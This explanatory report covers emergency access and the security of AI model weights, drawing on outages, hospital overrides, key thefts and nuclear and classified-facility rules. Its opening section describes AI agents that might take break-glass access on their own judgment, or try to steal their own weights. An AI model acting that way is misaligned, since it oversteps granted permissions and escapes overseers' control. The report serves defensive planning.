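
Laboratories increasingly use AI agents, which can carry out tasks on their own, for engineering work. An agent could notice an outage and try to repair it before any person has woken up. Government guidance points towards requiring human approval before an agent gets emergency access. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), from Australia's cyber security agency, ASD, recommends human approval for actions where mistakes would have serious consequences, including system resets and sending data out of a network. It also recommends that people, not the agent, decide which actions need approval, and that agents be unable to change their own privileges. ASD wrote these as general rules for agents, but an agent that could use a break-glass account whenever it judged the situation urgent would violate all of them.

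ASD gives the example of an agent that is told to keep a system running as much as possible and might turn off security updates to avoid restarts. During an outage, an agent told to restore a model quickly might likewise treat emergency access as a shortcut. In an August notice, ASD (2026) again recommended that a person review, approve and monitor what agents do. Thiergart and colleagues go further and count a model that tries to steal its own weights as a kind of insider threat, though their first draft has no measures specifically for it.

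AWS advises against giving its break-glass role to any automated system, though it does not mention AI agents specifically. A role held by such a system would be "a standing administrative credential with a misleading name", and automating its use would make it harder to tell who was responsible. But AWS also recommends a second, independent administrator in case the break-glass role fails, and suggests using an automated deployment system for this. An AI agent that operates the deployment system may already have the powers that the break-glass rules were meant to deny it. A laboratory therefore has to check which administrator rights its agents can obtain by any route.

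Agents can also gain access through an engineer who opens a break-glass session on the computer where the agent is running. The agent may be able to act within that session, and the log would show only the engineer's name. ASD recommends giving each agent its own identity. During an emergency, the agent can still collect error messages, suggest a repair and prepare the access request from its ordinary account, while the engineer works in the emergency session on a computer with no agent on it.

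## What have outages and override records shown?

Emergency access has gone wrong in three main ways. At Facebook, Google and Cloudflare, it was so hard to use that it delayed repairs. Staff at a Norwegian hospital used it so often that nobody could check it for misuse. At other organisations, thieves obtained secrets or logins because staff made mistakes when repairing systems or helping people who seemed to be locked out. Many of the published accounts come from the companies that failed, which know most about what happened but also have reasons to leave things out.

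### Emergency access that was too hard to use

On 4 October 2021, Facebook disconnected all its data centres by mistake. During routine maintenance, someone ran a command to check the spare capacity of the backbone, the network that links the data centres. The command cut every connection instead, and a bug kept an automatic checking tool from stopping it. Facebook (2021) explained the next day that its smaller sites then stopped sending out the routes the rest of the internet uses to reach them, as they are designed to when they lose contact with the data centres. *The Router Change That Deleted Facebook* (2026) gives times from Cloudflare, which carries and protects traffic for many websites. Cloudflare saw a burst of routing changes at about 15:40 UTC, and by 15:58 Facebook had effectively vanished from the internet.

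Facebook's engineers could not connect remotely because its normal network and its separate emergency network were both down. Many of their diagnostic tools had also stopped working. Someone had to go to the data centres and plug a monitor into the servers, according to Popular Science's *Facebook has an explanation for its massive Monday outage*. It took extra time to get engineers in and working because Facebook had made the buildings hard to enter and the routers hard to alter, even for someone standing next to them.

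According to Data Center Dynamics' *Facebook blames major outage on maintenance work*, employees could not enter their offices or use the company's security login. The article reports that the outage lasted seven hours, while Reuters reported nearly six. Facebook restored its services gradually to avoid surges in traffic and power, so the two reports may have used different end times. Facebook did not say how much of the delay was due to security.

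Santosh Janardhan, Facebook's vice-president of infrastructure, thought much better daily security was worth a slower recovery from a rare failure. That reasoning supports the hardened routers, which would also slow a thief, but it hardly justifies a login that stopped working only because it depended on the failed network.

During an outage like Facebook's, nobody could copy a laboratory's weights out over the backbone, because it would be down. The risk would move to the site, where engineers who seldom visit would arrive in a hurry and the guards might have no working computer to look them up on. A printed list of the people allowed to make emergency repairs, with photographs, would let guards check them without a computer.

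Google had a smaller failure on 27 September 2012 that also took longer to fix than it should have. Its employees shared some passwords through an internal password manager, which Google had built years earlier for a small group of administrators. *Building Secure and Reliable Systems* (Adkins, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) describes how an email about a new wifi password for the company's buses sent many employees to the password manager at once. The main copy of the service stopped responding, the traffic moved to a second copy, and that failed too. The engineer on call had never dealt with such a failure, because the service had not had an outage in five years.

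Restarting the password manager required a smart card, and Google kept these cards in safes at several offices. A colleague in Australia could not open the safe there because its combination was stored in the password manager. Another in California had memorised the combination to a different safe and fetched a card, but it produced an error message. The Australian team had their safe drilled open, which took an hour, and the cards inside produced the same error. After another hour, the engineers realised that they had been inserting the card the wrong way round, having taken a green light on the reader to mean it was in correctly.

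The card requirement worked throughout, since nobody could restart the service without a card. The team was poorly prepared, however, because the safe's combination depended on the same service that the card inside was meant to restart, and they had not practised a restart. If staff can drill a safe open in an hour, a thief with enough time can too, so emergency logins or keys that a laboratory keeps in a safe should not be enough on their own to unlock the weights.

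Cloudflare had a similar circular dependency 13 years later. Its network failed for about two hours and ten minutes on 18 November 2025, and again for about 25 minutes on 5 December, this time for 28 per cent of the applications behind it. In both cases a faulty configuration change had spread worldwide within seconds. Two weeks after the December outage, Cloudflare admitted in its plan *Code Orange* (2025) that its security systems had kept staff from the tools they needed for the repair. Some customers were also locked out of their settings during the November outage, because the login page used Turnstile, Cloudflare's test for telling people from bots, which was down.

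Cloudflare's *Code Orange* update of May 2026 explains that a failure of the company's network can cut off the engineers who would repair it, because Cloudflare protects its own systems with its own products. Only a handful of people could use the emergency "break-glass" routes, which gave access to a limited set of tools. Cloudflare has since built backup authorisation for 18 key services, and more than 200 staff practised using the emergency routes in a drill on 7 April 2026.

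A laboratory should copy only part of this. Giving more people emergency access speeds up repairs, but each extra login is another that a thief could steal. The faster repairs probably justify that risk for systems that route traffic or diagnose faults, but not for the keys to the weights.

Cloudflare also reviewed how each product should respond when part of it fails. Where possible, products now use the last settings that worked. Otherwise, some let traffic through with reduced checks, which engineers call failing open, and others block it, which they call failing closed. The filter that caused the November outage would now fail open. *Reliability, security, and AI risk*, a set of notes that applies the first chapter of Google's book to AI laboratories, warns that failing open suits accidents better than attacks, because an attacker can exploit the fault. A laboratory could reasonably let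 a bot filter on its public website fail open, but the limit on outgoing traffic from machines that hold weights should fail closed.

Even a short outage is dangerous if it stops staff from monitoring the network. At 10 gigabits per second, a thief could copy nearly all of a two-terabyte model in 25 minutes, and make almost five copies during an outage as long as Cloudflare's in November. A hardware limit on traffic would still work during an outage if it didn't depend on the systems that had failed.

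In one of its annual disaster exercises, Google tested emergency logins and monitoring together. Engineers tried to log in with break-glass credentials while the standard access services were down. The team that watches for intruders confirmed that the right alert had gone off and that the request was genuine. If Google had tested only the login, it could have missed a fault in the alert.

In 2019 Google rehearsed its response to a major earthquake in the San Francisco Bay Area. One question was how teams elsewhere would take control of systems if the local engineers could not hand them over. At an AI laboratory, such a takeover would also be a security risk, because a thief could claim to be on the replacement team while the people who would normally check that claim were out of reach.

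### Overrides that nobody could check

Hospitals have far more experience with emergency overrides than AI laboratories do. A doctor may urgently need the records of an unconscious patient they have never treated, so some record systems let staff exceed their normal permissions if they give a reason. *A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems* (Rostad and Edsberg, 2006) examined the access logs of a Norwegian hospital whose electronic record system used such overrides extensively.

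Rostad and Edsberg found that staff used the overrides too often and too widely for them to count as exceptions. The log was also too large to check for misuse, and many of the reasons in it were uninformative or came from a ready-made list. Some of the more informative reasons pointed to ordinary needs that the normal permissions did not cover, so the heavy use does not mean that staff were snooping. Rostad and Edsberg suggested using these reasons to design better permissions. *Access Control in Healthcare Information Systems*, a later doctoral thesis, takes the same approach and argues that designers first need to understand how healthcare works.

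Checking only a sample of overrides may not help much. *Access Control in Heterogenous Health Care Systems*, a Norwegian study that simulated two scenarios in a fictional record system, concluded that a large hospital could not feasibly check all its overrides, and that checking even a few per cent would be a very large job. The study compared permissions based on a person's job with permissions based on decisions about a patient's care. It found that switching to decision-based permissions would probably ease the problem and save staff a lot of time, though a simulation is weaker evidence than a trial in a working hospital.

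If a reviewer at a laboratory needs ten minutes to check one override, ten overrides a month would take less than two hours. Ten thousand would take about 1,670 hours, the full working time of roughly ten people, who would have to spot one theft among thousands of legitimate overrides.

*Log Analysis of Human Computer Interactions Regarding Break The Glass Accesses* (Ferreira, Farinha and colleagues, 2013) studied overrides that staff used to open genetic reports. It describes alerting a responsible person by email, text message or phone after each override, so that this person can find out whether it was justified. This suits an AI laboratory well as long as overrides are rare, because people will stop reading alerts that arrive all day.

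Hospitals have more reason than AI developers to allow frequent overrides, because a patient can die while a doctor waits for permission. An engineer who needs emergency access every week for routine work should have normal permission to do it. That would leave few enough overrides for someone to check each one.

### A signing key outside its protected network

Microsoft's loss of a signing key closely parallels losing the key to a set of weights. A login service uses a signing key to create proof that someone has logged in, and a thief with the key can forge that proof. In 2023 a hacking group with links to China, which Microsoft calls Storm-0558, used a stolen Microsoft key to get into email accounts at about 25 organisations. According to *Chinese cyberspies obtained Microsoft signing key from Windows crash dump* (Paganini, 2023), the intrusion began on 15 May, and a customer reported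 it on 16 June.

That September, Microsoft's *Results of Major Technical Investigations for Storm-0558 Key Acquisition* (2023) offered an explanation. A system that signed logins for consumer accounts had crashed in April 2021, producing a crash dump, a copy of a program's memory that engineers use to find the fault. The dump should have left out the signing key, but a timing bug let it in, and Microsoft's systems did not detect it. Engineers then moved the dump from an isolated network to a debugging system on the corporate network. The hackers later took over the account of an engineer who had access to that system. TechTarget's *How Storm 0558 hackers stole an MSA key from Microsoft* counts six security mistakes in Microsoft's account. *Microsoft signing key compromise*, from the cloud security company Wiz, says only that the debugging server "may have contained" the dump.

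On 12 March 2024 Microsoft corrected its original statement, saying it had not found any crash dump that contained the key. Its leading hypothesis was still that operational errors had let the key out of its protected system and that the hackers had then reached it through the debugging system. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel that included industry experts, criticised Microsoft in 2024 for taking months to make the correction. The board concluded that the intrusion had been preventable and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate.

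The board's report also connects the theft to an earlier outage. Microsoft used to replace these signing keys by hand, but stopped in 2021 after the process led to a major failure of its cloud services. The stolen key dated from 2016 and still worked in 2023. Stopping the replacements removed one cause of outages, but continuing them would have made the stolen key useless.

Nobody has established how the key got out, but a laboratory should still treat crash dumps as a risk. A dump from a server that is running a model could contain weights, keys or both. A dump with all the weights would be fairly easy to notice because of its size, but a key could go unnoticed in a small file. The laboratory can turn off full dumps on these servers, or encrypt them and let engineers examine them only inside the protected network. It can also scan dumps for secrets automatically, although Microsoft's checks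 missed the key if the company's original explanation was right.

Engineers who copy files during a repair can also look like thieves. Google recommends training them to take notes on their actions during an incident, so that they can later tell those actions from an attacker's.

The theft of weights could be even harder to discover than the theft of Microsoft's key, because a thief who had copied a model would never need to reconnect to the developer's servers. Storm-0558 had to keep connecting to Microsoft's servers to read email, which gave a customer the chance to notice.

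### Recovery keys after the CrowdStrike failure

Repairing many computers at once can expose the keys to their encrypted drives, because staff have to hand out so many keys in a short time. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike released a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but many of the computers could no longer start normally, and people had to repair them one at a time. If a computer's drive was encrypted, the repair often required its recovery key, a 48-digit number that unlocks the drive. Organisations that kept their recovery keys on a crashed server had to repair that server first.

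There is no well-known case of a thief using a recovery key from that day. A key is useless without its drive, but it can keep working until someone replaces it. If an employee wrote one down in July and lost the laptop in September, anyone who found both the note and the laptop could read the drive. A laboratory should therefore replace every recovery key that staff used in a mass repair, starting with the keys for computers used by people who work with weights.

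Criminals took advantage of the confusion. The US cyber security agency, CISA, warned of phishing, the use of deceptive messages to steal logins or spread malicious software. CrowdStrike warned that people were posing as its support staff in emails and phone calls, and that one malicious file was disguised as a repair tool. Such messages are more convincing during an outage because staff expect unusual instructions, sometimes from people they don't know. A laboratory can tell staff in advance where genuine repair instructions will appear, and choose a place that will still work if email and the main login are down.

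### Help desks that let impostors in

An employee who loses the phone or physical key they use as a second login factor needs someone to reset their login. A thief can call the help desk and pretend to be that employee. If the help desk is fooled, it lets the thief bypass the second factor, however strong that factor is.

Intruders got into the British retailer Marks & Spencer in this or a similar way in April 2025. In July, its chairman, Archie Norman, told a parliamentary committee that they had used "sophisticated impersonation", with a real person's details, and had got in partly through a third party. He did not say exactly what the impostor had asked for. The company stopped taking online orders for more than six weeks and expected the attack to cost it about £300 million in profit. The intruders also took customers' personal data.

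In July 2025 Clorox, an American maker of cleaning products, sued its help-desk contractor, Cognizant, over an August 2023 attack that allegedly involved a much simpler deception. Clorox says help-desk staff gave a caller passwords and reset the second factor without checking the caller's identity, and it puts the damage at about $380 million. Cognizant replied that Clorox had hired it for only a narrow set of help-desk services and had poor defences. The complaint quotes from the calls but gives only Clorox's account.

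After the attacks on British retailers in 2025, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre advised companies to review how their help desks confirm identity before resetting a password, especially for accounts with high-level access. Calling the employee back on a number already on file would stop many impostors, but not one who had taken over that phone number. Calling the police agency named in an emergency data request would likewise expose many fraudulent requests.

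A laboratory can bar its help desk from resetting logins for the few accounts that can reach weights or their keys. An employee who is locked out would instead have to appear in person before two colleagues who know them. The employee could lose a day's work, but protecting the model is worth that. The rule has to hold during a large outage too, when hundreds of people are locked out and an impostor calling the help desk would attract little attention.

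An attacker can also use a stolen administrator login to destroy data. *Reliability, security, and AI risk* describes a 2014 attack on Code Spaces, a company that stored programmers' code. The attacker took over its administrative tools, deleted all its data, including the backups, and put it out of business within hours. A laboratory's spare copy of its weights should therefore have different administrators from the original.

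### Which failures would expose weights?

Help-desk impersonation and badly handled crash dumps are the most serious of these failures for a laboratory, because either could give a thief a key to the weights or a login with access to them. The thief would not need a real outage or have to go near the building. Both failures also leave the service running normally, so no one has an immediate reason to investigate.

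Slow emergency access mostly delays recovery. Facebook, Google and Cloudflare do not mention any intruder who benefited from the delays in their accounts. The danger comes afterwards, if frustrated engineers keep private copies of passwords or leave emergency sessions open, or if managers drop a safeguard because it once caused an outage, as Microsoft did.

The harm from frequent overrides depends on what they allow. In a hospital, an override opens the patient's record, so each unjustified use exposes private information. In a laboratory that separates restarting a server from reading the weights, engineers could use a restart override every day without exposing the model. If the same override also allowed decryption, a thief's use of it would be logged among so many routine uses that nobody would have time to review them.

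A laboratory with limited time and money should therefore secure its help desk and crash dumps before speeding up emergency logins. The order might change if hospitals or emergency services came to depend on a model, because a long outage could then endanger people. Even then, running the model at a second site would shorten the outage more safely than giving more people access to the keys.

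## How do nuclear plants and classified facilities relax security in an emergency?

A US nuclear plant may suspend security measures in an emergency if public safety immediately depends on it and a licensed reactor operator approves. The plant must restore the measures as soon as conditions permit and report what it did. US intelligence facilities must let rescuers in, escort them as far as is practical, and deal afterwards with any classified information they saw. Officials wrote both sets of exceptions in advance so that staff don't have to improvise them during an emergency.

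### Doors and alarms at a nuclear plant

The main US rule is 10 CFR 73.55 (Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations, section 73.55). The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civilian reactors, wrote it to prevent sabotage that could damage a reactor's core or its spent fuel. *Requirements for physical protection of licensed activities in nuclear power reactors*, in the government's online edition of the code (eCFR), gives the text as of July 2026.

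A barrier surrounds a nuclear plant's protected area, which contains vital areas such as the control room and the spent fuel pool. People normally have to pass at least two barriers to reach vital equipment. At the outer barrier, guards confirm each person's identity and permission to enter, then search for weapons, explosives and anything else a saboteur could use. The only outsiders the rule exempts from this search are police on official duty. It does not mention fire or ambulance crews.

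Paragraph (g)(5) requires the plant to design its access system so that authorised people can get in or out rapidly, both during an emergency and in a situation that could become one. The plant's procedures must also give authorised emergency staff prompt access to the affected areas and equipment. The paragraph sets no time limit and leaves the details to the plant, so the plant must decide before an emergency whom it will admit and how. Emergency exits must have alarms and locks that let people out promptly but still control entry, like a server-hall door with a panic bar inside and a card reader outside.

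Every plant also has two alarm stations, where staff watch the sensors and cameras around the clock. Under paragraph (i)(4), an operator in one station cannot switch off a lock or change the status of a sensor at an entrance to a protected or vital area unless the operator in the other knows and agrees. This prevents one bribed, threatened or mistaken operator from opening an entrance alone. Emergency exits must still open promptly, so the rule does not trap anyone inside.

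A single act of sabotage must not be able to disable both stations. But a fire could still empty one, and the remaining operator would then have no second operator to agree with. The plant would presumably have to use its authority to suspend security.

During a power cut, sensors and cameras on the perimeter must keep running from an uninterruptible supply, and the system must show automatically when it has switched to backup power. A data centre needs the same protection, since a fire department may cut the power to the whole site for hours.

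### Suspending a security measure

The power to suspend security grew out of a broader rule about reactor emergencies. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *FirstEnergy Nuclear Operating Company, FirstEnergy Nuclear Generation, LLC, Beaver Valley Power Station* (2019) traces that rule to 1983, when the NRC published paragraphs (x) and (y) of 10 CFR 50.54, a section on the conditions of reactor licences. These paragraphs let a plant take reasonable steps that break its licence conditions if public health and safety require them and no comparable step would comply with the licence. A senior operator, licensed by the NRC to work a reactor's controls and direct other operators, had to approve the steps. In 1986 the NRC applied the same test to suspending security measures, and in 2009 it moved that wording to paragraph (p) of 10 CFR 73.55.

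Under paragraph (p), a plant may suspend any security measure in an emergency if public health and safety immediately require it and no alternative that would protect people adequately and comply with the plant's licence is "immediately apparent". The operator therefore does not have to search for a better option while the danger grows.

The people who run the reactor, rather than the guards, must approve a suspension of security measures before it begins. They are better placed to judge whether a locked door or a slow search could turn a fault into an accident. The rule doesn't require anyone to consult the security supervisor about an emergency suspension.

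Paragraph (p) also covers severe weather that endangers the guards. In a hurricane, for example, a plant might bring its armed outdoor patrols inside. A licensed operator still makes the decision, but with input from a security supervisor or manager.

Neither provision lets a guard at the gate suspend anything. When an ambulance arrives, the guard follows the procedures for prompt access, which are part of the normal rules. A laboratory should copy this division. It can anticipate evacuations, ambulance calls and visits from fire crews, so it can write standing procedures for them that staff can follow without seeking approval, and reserve suspensions for problems that no procedure covers.

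### When the approver's job disappears

For years, a plant that had closed for good and removed the fuel from its reactor still needed a licensed senior operator to approve a suspension of security, even though it no longer needed one for any other work. Certified fuel handlers, who have completed an NRC-approved training programme but hold no operator's licence, look after the spent fuel at such plants. In 1996 the NRC let them approve departures from licence conditions under 50.54(y), but it did not make the same change to the security rule.

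In 2018, FirstEnergy asked for an exemption for three plants, with four reactors in total, that it planned to close by October 2021. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission granted it in June 2019, but it would take effect at each plant only after the company certified that the reactor had permanently shut down and its fuel had been removed. The regulator reasoned that fuel handlers had enough training to decide when to suspend security, and that the conditions for a suspension and the duty to restore security would stay the same. It added that, without the exemption, it was unclear how a closed plant would suspend security.

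The NRC amended 73.55 again in March 2026, when it issued Part 53, a new set of licensing rules for many kinds of reactor. Paragraph (p) now also lets a "generally licensed reactor operator", a Part 53 category, approve a suspension where applicable. It still does not mention certified fuel handlers, so a closed plant without an exemption appears to have the old problem.

AI companies reorganise far more often than nuclear plants close. If a laboratory's emergency plan names a "head of infrastructure security" as the only approver and the company abolishes that post, staff may not discover until the next outage that nobody can give approval. The plan needs to name deputies, and someone has to check the list whenever jobs change.

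### Checking safety and security against each other

Many conflicts between safety and security begin with an ordinary change to a building or procedure. The NRC added 10 CFR 73.58 in 2009 to catch them. According to CustomsMobile's *Safety/security interface requirements for nuclear power reactors*, a reprint of the section as of May 2025, a plant must assess how a change could harm safety or security, including the site's emergency plan, before making it. The rule covers both planned and unexpected changes, such as maintenance, new access restrictions or a change in guards' duties. If the plant finds a conflict, it must tell the appropriate staff and take steps to compensate.

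Suppose a laboratory's security team wants to lock a corridor between two server halls. Under a rule like 73.58, the fire safety team would first check whether anyone needs the corridor to escape and whether the fire department's key opens the new lock. Likewise, if the fire safety team wanted to prop open a door during building work, the security team would decide whether the opening needed a guard.

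The nuclear requirement to check how security changes affect safety might have helped South Korea's Daejeon data centre, which kept fire inspectors off its secure floors before the 2025 fire. Anyone properly assessing that restriction should have asked how firefighters would learn the layout. This is probably the easiest nuclear requirement for a laboratory to adopt, because it needs only a form, two people who understand the building, and the authority to stop a change.

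### The June 2026 proposal

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (2026) has proposed replacing many of these detailed requirements with broader performance goals, in response to an executive order to reduce unnecessary burdens on the nuclear industry. The agency estimates net savings to itself and the industry of between $561 million and $1.01 billion over 30 years, depending on how heavily it discounts future savings. Plants that already comply with 73.55 would not have to change anything.

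| Subject | Text in July 2026 | June 2026 proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Rescuers | Procedures must give authorised emergency staff prompt access | In urgent circumstances, the plant may admit people under its visitor and escort rules |
| Locks and sensors at entrances | Both alarm-station operators must agree to a change | No change |
| Suspending security | Paragraph (p) | Almost no change |
| Safety and security checks | A separate section, 73.58, with examples and a duty to tell staff about conflicts | One sentence in 73.55 |
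| Emergency exits | Alarms, and locks that allow prompt exit | No specific requirement |
| Alarm records | The plant records each alarm, its cause and its outcome | No specific requirement |
| Armed responders | At least ten | The plant decides how many it needs |

The Union of Concerned Scientists' *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026) objects that the proposal would let plant owners "dramatically weaken" their defences and is meant to save them money. The NRC replies in effect that the goals stay the same and that many of the deleted details would remain in its guidance as voluntary measures. The dispute is largely about armed attacks, which concern most laboratories less than insider theft does.

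The new wording on rescuers matters most for emergencies. The visitor rules require a government-issued identity card and an escort. Read literally, they would require a plant to check each firefighter's card at the gate or suspend the requirement under paragraph (p). The plant could avoid this problem by authorising local crews in advance, because it would still have to design its access system to let authorised people in quickly.

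A laboratory would do better to follow the existing text, since firefighters don't need the laboratory's permission to enter and an escort can't follow them into smoke.

The proposal was open for comment until 27 July 2026 and had apparently not taken effect by late October. On 28 October, *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK’d* (gHale, 2026) described a different rule as the first major change to reactor regulations that the NRC had finalised under the executive order.

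### Rescuers in a secret room

The strictest US rules for protecting information apply to a SCIF, a room or building approved for the most sensitive intelligence. Chapter 12 of the National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *Technical Specifications for Construction and Management of Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2021) requires each one to have an emergency plan. The facility's security officer writes it, and the accrediting official, who approves the facility for secret work, has to approve the plan too. It must cover:

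- fires, natural disasters and civil unrest;
- failure of the intrusion alarms;
- the admission of emergency personnel;
- the protection of both people and classified information;
- evacuation and emergency destruction.

Everyone who works there must know the plan. At least once a year, the security officer reviews it and staff hold a drill.

Under the rule on rescuers, emergency personnel and their equipment "shall be allowed access", with an escort "to the degree practical". The chapter sets no time limit for letting them in; its phrase "without delay" applies to inspectors who hold the right security clearance. Rescuers exposed to classified information must sign an inadvertent disclosure statement "when feasible", but the rule does not require a debriefing interview or anything else of them afterwards.

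Staff must escort and watch any other uncleared visitor at all times, and use lights, signs or some other signal to warn colleagues that the visitor is in the room. The exception for rescuers relaxes the escort rule but does not remove it.

The disclosure statement would do little to help a laboratory protect its weights. A firefighter might read a secret document on a desk and remember it, but nobody can memorise a trillion weights by looking at a server. After a fire, a laboratory learns more by counting its drives than by having rescuers sign statements. A statement might still be worthwhile if rescuers saw something they could remember, such as a whiteboard describing a model's architecture.

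Under another rule in the chapter, the combinations to a SCIF's entrance doors should be kept in a different SCIF, or somewhere else agreed with the accrediting official. This guards against the kind of lockout Google had in 2012, when a safe's combination was stored in the system that had failed. A laboratory with two sites could keep each site's emergency combinations at the other.

The intelligence directive behind these specifications has changed since 2021. *Leasing SCIF Space* (Stolley, Griffin and Gilmore, 2025) describes a 2025 update as the largest change to SCIF standards in 15 years, with significant additions on radio-frequency and electromagnetic threats. A laboratory that wants to copy the emergency provisions should start from the current edition.

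### Locking up before leaving

New Zealand's government tells its agencies to secure their systems before an evacuation. The rule is in *Emergency Procedures* (2025), a section of the information security manual from GCSB, the country's signals intelligence agency. Staff should follow their end-of-day routine, which includes putting away storage media, logging off and locking safes. The rule is meant to stop an intruder from reading open documents or using a computer that somebody left logged in.

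The manual also calls the safety of staff "of paramount importance". Staff may leave without securing anything if they or a fire warden can immediately see that staying would cause serious injury or death, or make an injury worse. They must then tell a warden as soon as possible, and someone should secure the site once it is safe.

The New Zealand rule is sensible for a small office where locking up takes a few seconds, but its exception is too narrow for a large building. In the first minutes of a fire, people on another floor often can't tell that they are in danger. At the US embassy in Moscow in 1991, the head of the communications unit assumed the alarm was false and went to reset it. Someone following the New Zealand rule might likewise keep locking cabinets because they can't yet see smoke.

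The manual's layout adds to the risk. The safety exception appears among the reasons for the rule, while the numbered requirement that agencies must follow mentions only securing information before leaving. An agency that copied only the requirement into its evacuation plan would omit the safety exception.

A laboratory can get most of the benefit without asking anyone to stay behind if its computers lock their screens when the fire alarm sounds and its doors lock behind the last person out. It is still worth keeping the rule that staff tell a warden about anything left unsecured, so that the first search after the fire starts at the right desk.

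### Removing or destroying secrets

US defence sites must also plan for emergencies in which locking up classified material is not enough. A Defense Department security checklist item, reproduced in STIG Viewer's *Classified Emergency Destruction Plans* (2026), requires plans to protect, remove or destroy the material in a fire, natural disaster, civil disturbance, terrorist incident or enemy action, and to recover it afterwards if necessary. Inspectors check that a site has written instructions and that employees can find them easily, for example on a safe or beside the exit from a vault. They treat a missing plan as a more serious fault than a plan that is hard to find.

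The National Counterintelligence and Security Center sets extra requirements for any sensitive compartmented information facility (SCIF) that attackers might overrun because of political instability, terrorism, crime or the host country's attitude. The facility's emergency plan must explain how to destroy or remove classified material when the power is out and there is nowhere outdoors to burn paper. Where the risk of hostile action is significant, the facility must keep only the material it needs for current work.

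For a laboratory, removing the drives that hold the weights is usually the worst option in an evacuation. Employees would carry them into a crowd while exit checks are suspended, and a guard could not tell someone saving the weights from someone stealing them. Removing the drives also keeps people in the building longer.

Weights are easier to destroy than paper, because a laboratory that holds an encrypted copy elsewhere can destroy the keys or drives at one site without losing the model. But destroying them at every fire alarm would turn each false alarm into an outage and give a saboteur an easy way to cause one. In an ordinary fire, encryption and locked doors should be enough. Destruction makes more sense at a site that an armed group or a hostile government might take over. The drone strikes on Amazon's data centres in the Gulf show that commercial sites can be targets in a war. A site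 at risk of takeover also needs a way to destroy the keys or drives without mains power.

### What a laboratory can borrow

Guards at nuclear plants search people on the way in, mainly because of what an intruder might bring. A laboratory mainly needs to stop people from carrying model weights out, so it has to search them as they leave. An evacuation interrupts those exit searches, and the reactor rule offers little help with them.

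The closest match in 73.55, and the part most relevant to theft, is a paragraph on mixed-oxide fuel, which contains plutonium that somebody might steal. The security supervisor and the operations manager on duty must both approve before anyone removes the locks from the equipment that moves this fuel. An armed officer watches until the locks are back on, and anyone who needs the controls in the fuel pool area must work in sight of a second person. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission proposes to delete the paragraph because it has never applied to any plant or applicant.

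A laboratory does better to require both an operations manager and a security manager to approve any emergency change that would give engineers closer access to the weights than to leave the decision to operations staff alone. A reactor operator can suspend security without consulting the guards because a few lost minutes could contribute to an accident that harms the public. A few minutes of model downtime usually costs only money, so a laboratory can wait for both approvals. Escape and rescue should not wait for either.

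The two-operator rule for locks and sensors should also transfer well, but it requires a second person on every shift, which a small company may find hard to afford. The second operator could work at another site so that one fire would not force both to evacuate, provided the link between the sites survives a power cut.

Restoring security after an emergency helps an AI laboratory less than it helps a nuclear plant. Once its guards are back, a plant can inspect its equipment for tampering and often repair what it finds. If someone copied a laboratory's model weights while security was relaxed, the laboratory can't undo the theft. It therefore has to find out what happened during that time by checking door records and camera footage and counting its drives.

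Both fields also rely on outside oversight. The NRC approves a plant's security plans, inspects the site and receives a report of each suspension of security measures. An accrediting official approves a SCIF's emergency plan and can suspend the facility's accreditation. If a laboratory writes its own rule, approves its own exceptions and reports only to itself, a manager under pressure to end an outage can apply the word "emergency" too broadly without anyone objecting. Sending each report to an outside auditor, or to a board member who isn't responsible for keeping the service running, would provide some of the missing oversight.

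Nuclear plants check the background of everyone who enters without an escort, test workers for drugs and alcohol, and run a programme to spot insiders who might cause harm. These checks make it less likely that both people applying a two-person rule are dishonest. A laboratory that adopts the rule without checking its staff gets less protection from it.

The nuclear rules have lasted for decades, which suggests that plants can work with them, but this is weak evidence that the rules stop intruders. In 2019, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission widened the group of people who could approve a suspension. It justified the change by pointing to these people's training and the wording of the rule, but cited no record of how past suspensions had gone.

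## What protects the weights once someone can reach the machines?

Someone who reaches the servers during an evacuation cannot read the model files on the drives without a key, and the keys should be in dedicated hardware. But any machine running the model has readable weights in the memory of its accelerators, the specialised chips that do most of the model's arithmetic.

### From the drive to the accelerator

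*Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), by the security company Pattern Labs and the AI developer Anthropic, describes how to run a model on someone else's computers without letting their owner copy it. The laboratory first encrypts the finished model and can then keep the files in ordinary cloud storage.

Encrypting the weights is pointless if a readable copy remains, whether left over from training or made by a careless backup. If the laboratory didn't train the model inside protected hardware, Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend tightening security on the training machines and destroying the readable training copy as soon as the encrypted one exists.

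Systems commonly use two keys. A data key encrypts the weights, and a master key, which stays inside the key management system, encrypts the data key. The laboratory can store the encrypted data key beside the weights, because no one can decrypt it without the master key.

To load the model, the server starts a trusted execution environment, a part of the machine whose memory even the operating system cannot read. The usual tools for inspecting a running program don't work there. The environment obtains the data key in four steps:

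1. The hardware computes a short fingerprint of the software that has started, and signs it with a key built into the chip.
2. The environment sends the signed fingerprint to the key management system, together with the encrypted data key and a temporary public key.
3. The key management system checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with that of the approved software.
4. If they match, it decrypts the data key, encrypts it again with the temporary public key and sends it back. Only that environment can open it and decrypt the weights.

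This remote check, called attestation, proves only which software is running, not who is standing beside the machine. A server in an evacuated building would still pass, so the key management system needs another way to detect an emergency at a site.

The check would also pass a program that leaks weights if somebody had slipped the leak into the approved version. Pattern Labs and Anthropic therefore want everyone involved to be able to inspect the source code, rebuild the program and confirm that the result is identical to the approved version.

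### Where to keep the keys

A laboratory's most convenient choice is its cloud provider's key management system, but an administrator could rewrite the key policy. Running the system on the laboratory's own machine avoids that risk, but such a system is harder to build securely and may have to communicate over the internet.

The laboratory can also run the key management system inside the trusted environment, so that the key never leaves protected hardware. According to Pattern Labs and Anthropic, RAND's two highest security levels effectively require this. But some trusted environments have no permanent storage, so the system would have to run continuously and keep its keys in encrypted memory. If a fire department cut all power to the site, the keys would be lost and nobody, including the laboratory, could read the files. A laboratory that chooses this design therefore needs a second key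 management system running at another site under equally strict rules.

For especially risky models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest keeping the key management system offline until a server needs to load weights. An intruder in an empty building could not request a key unless someone had left the system connected. However, outages would last longer if staff had to connect it by hand before any server could restart.

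### Readable weights in a running machine

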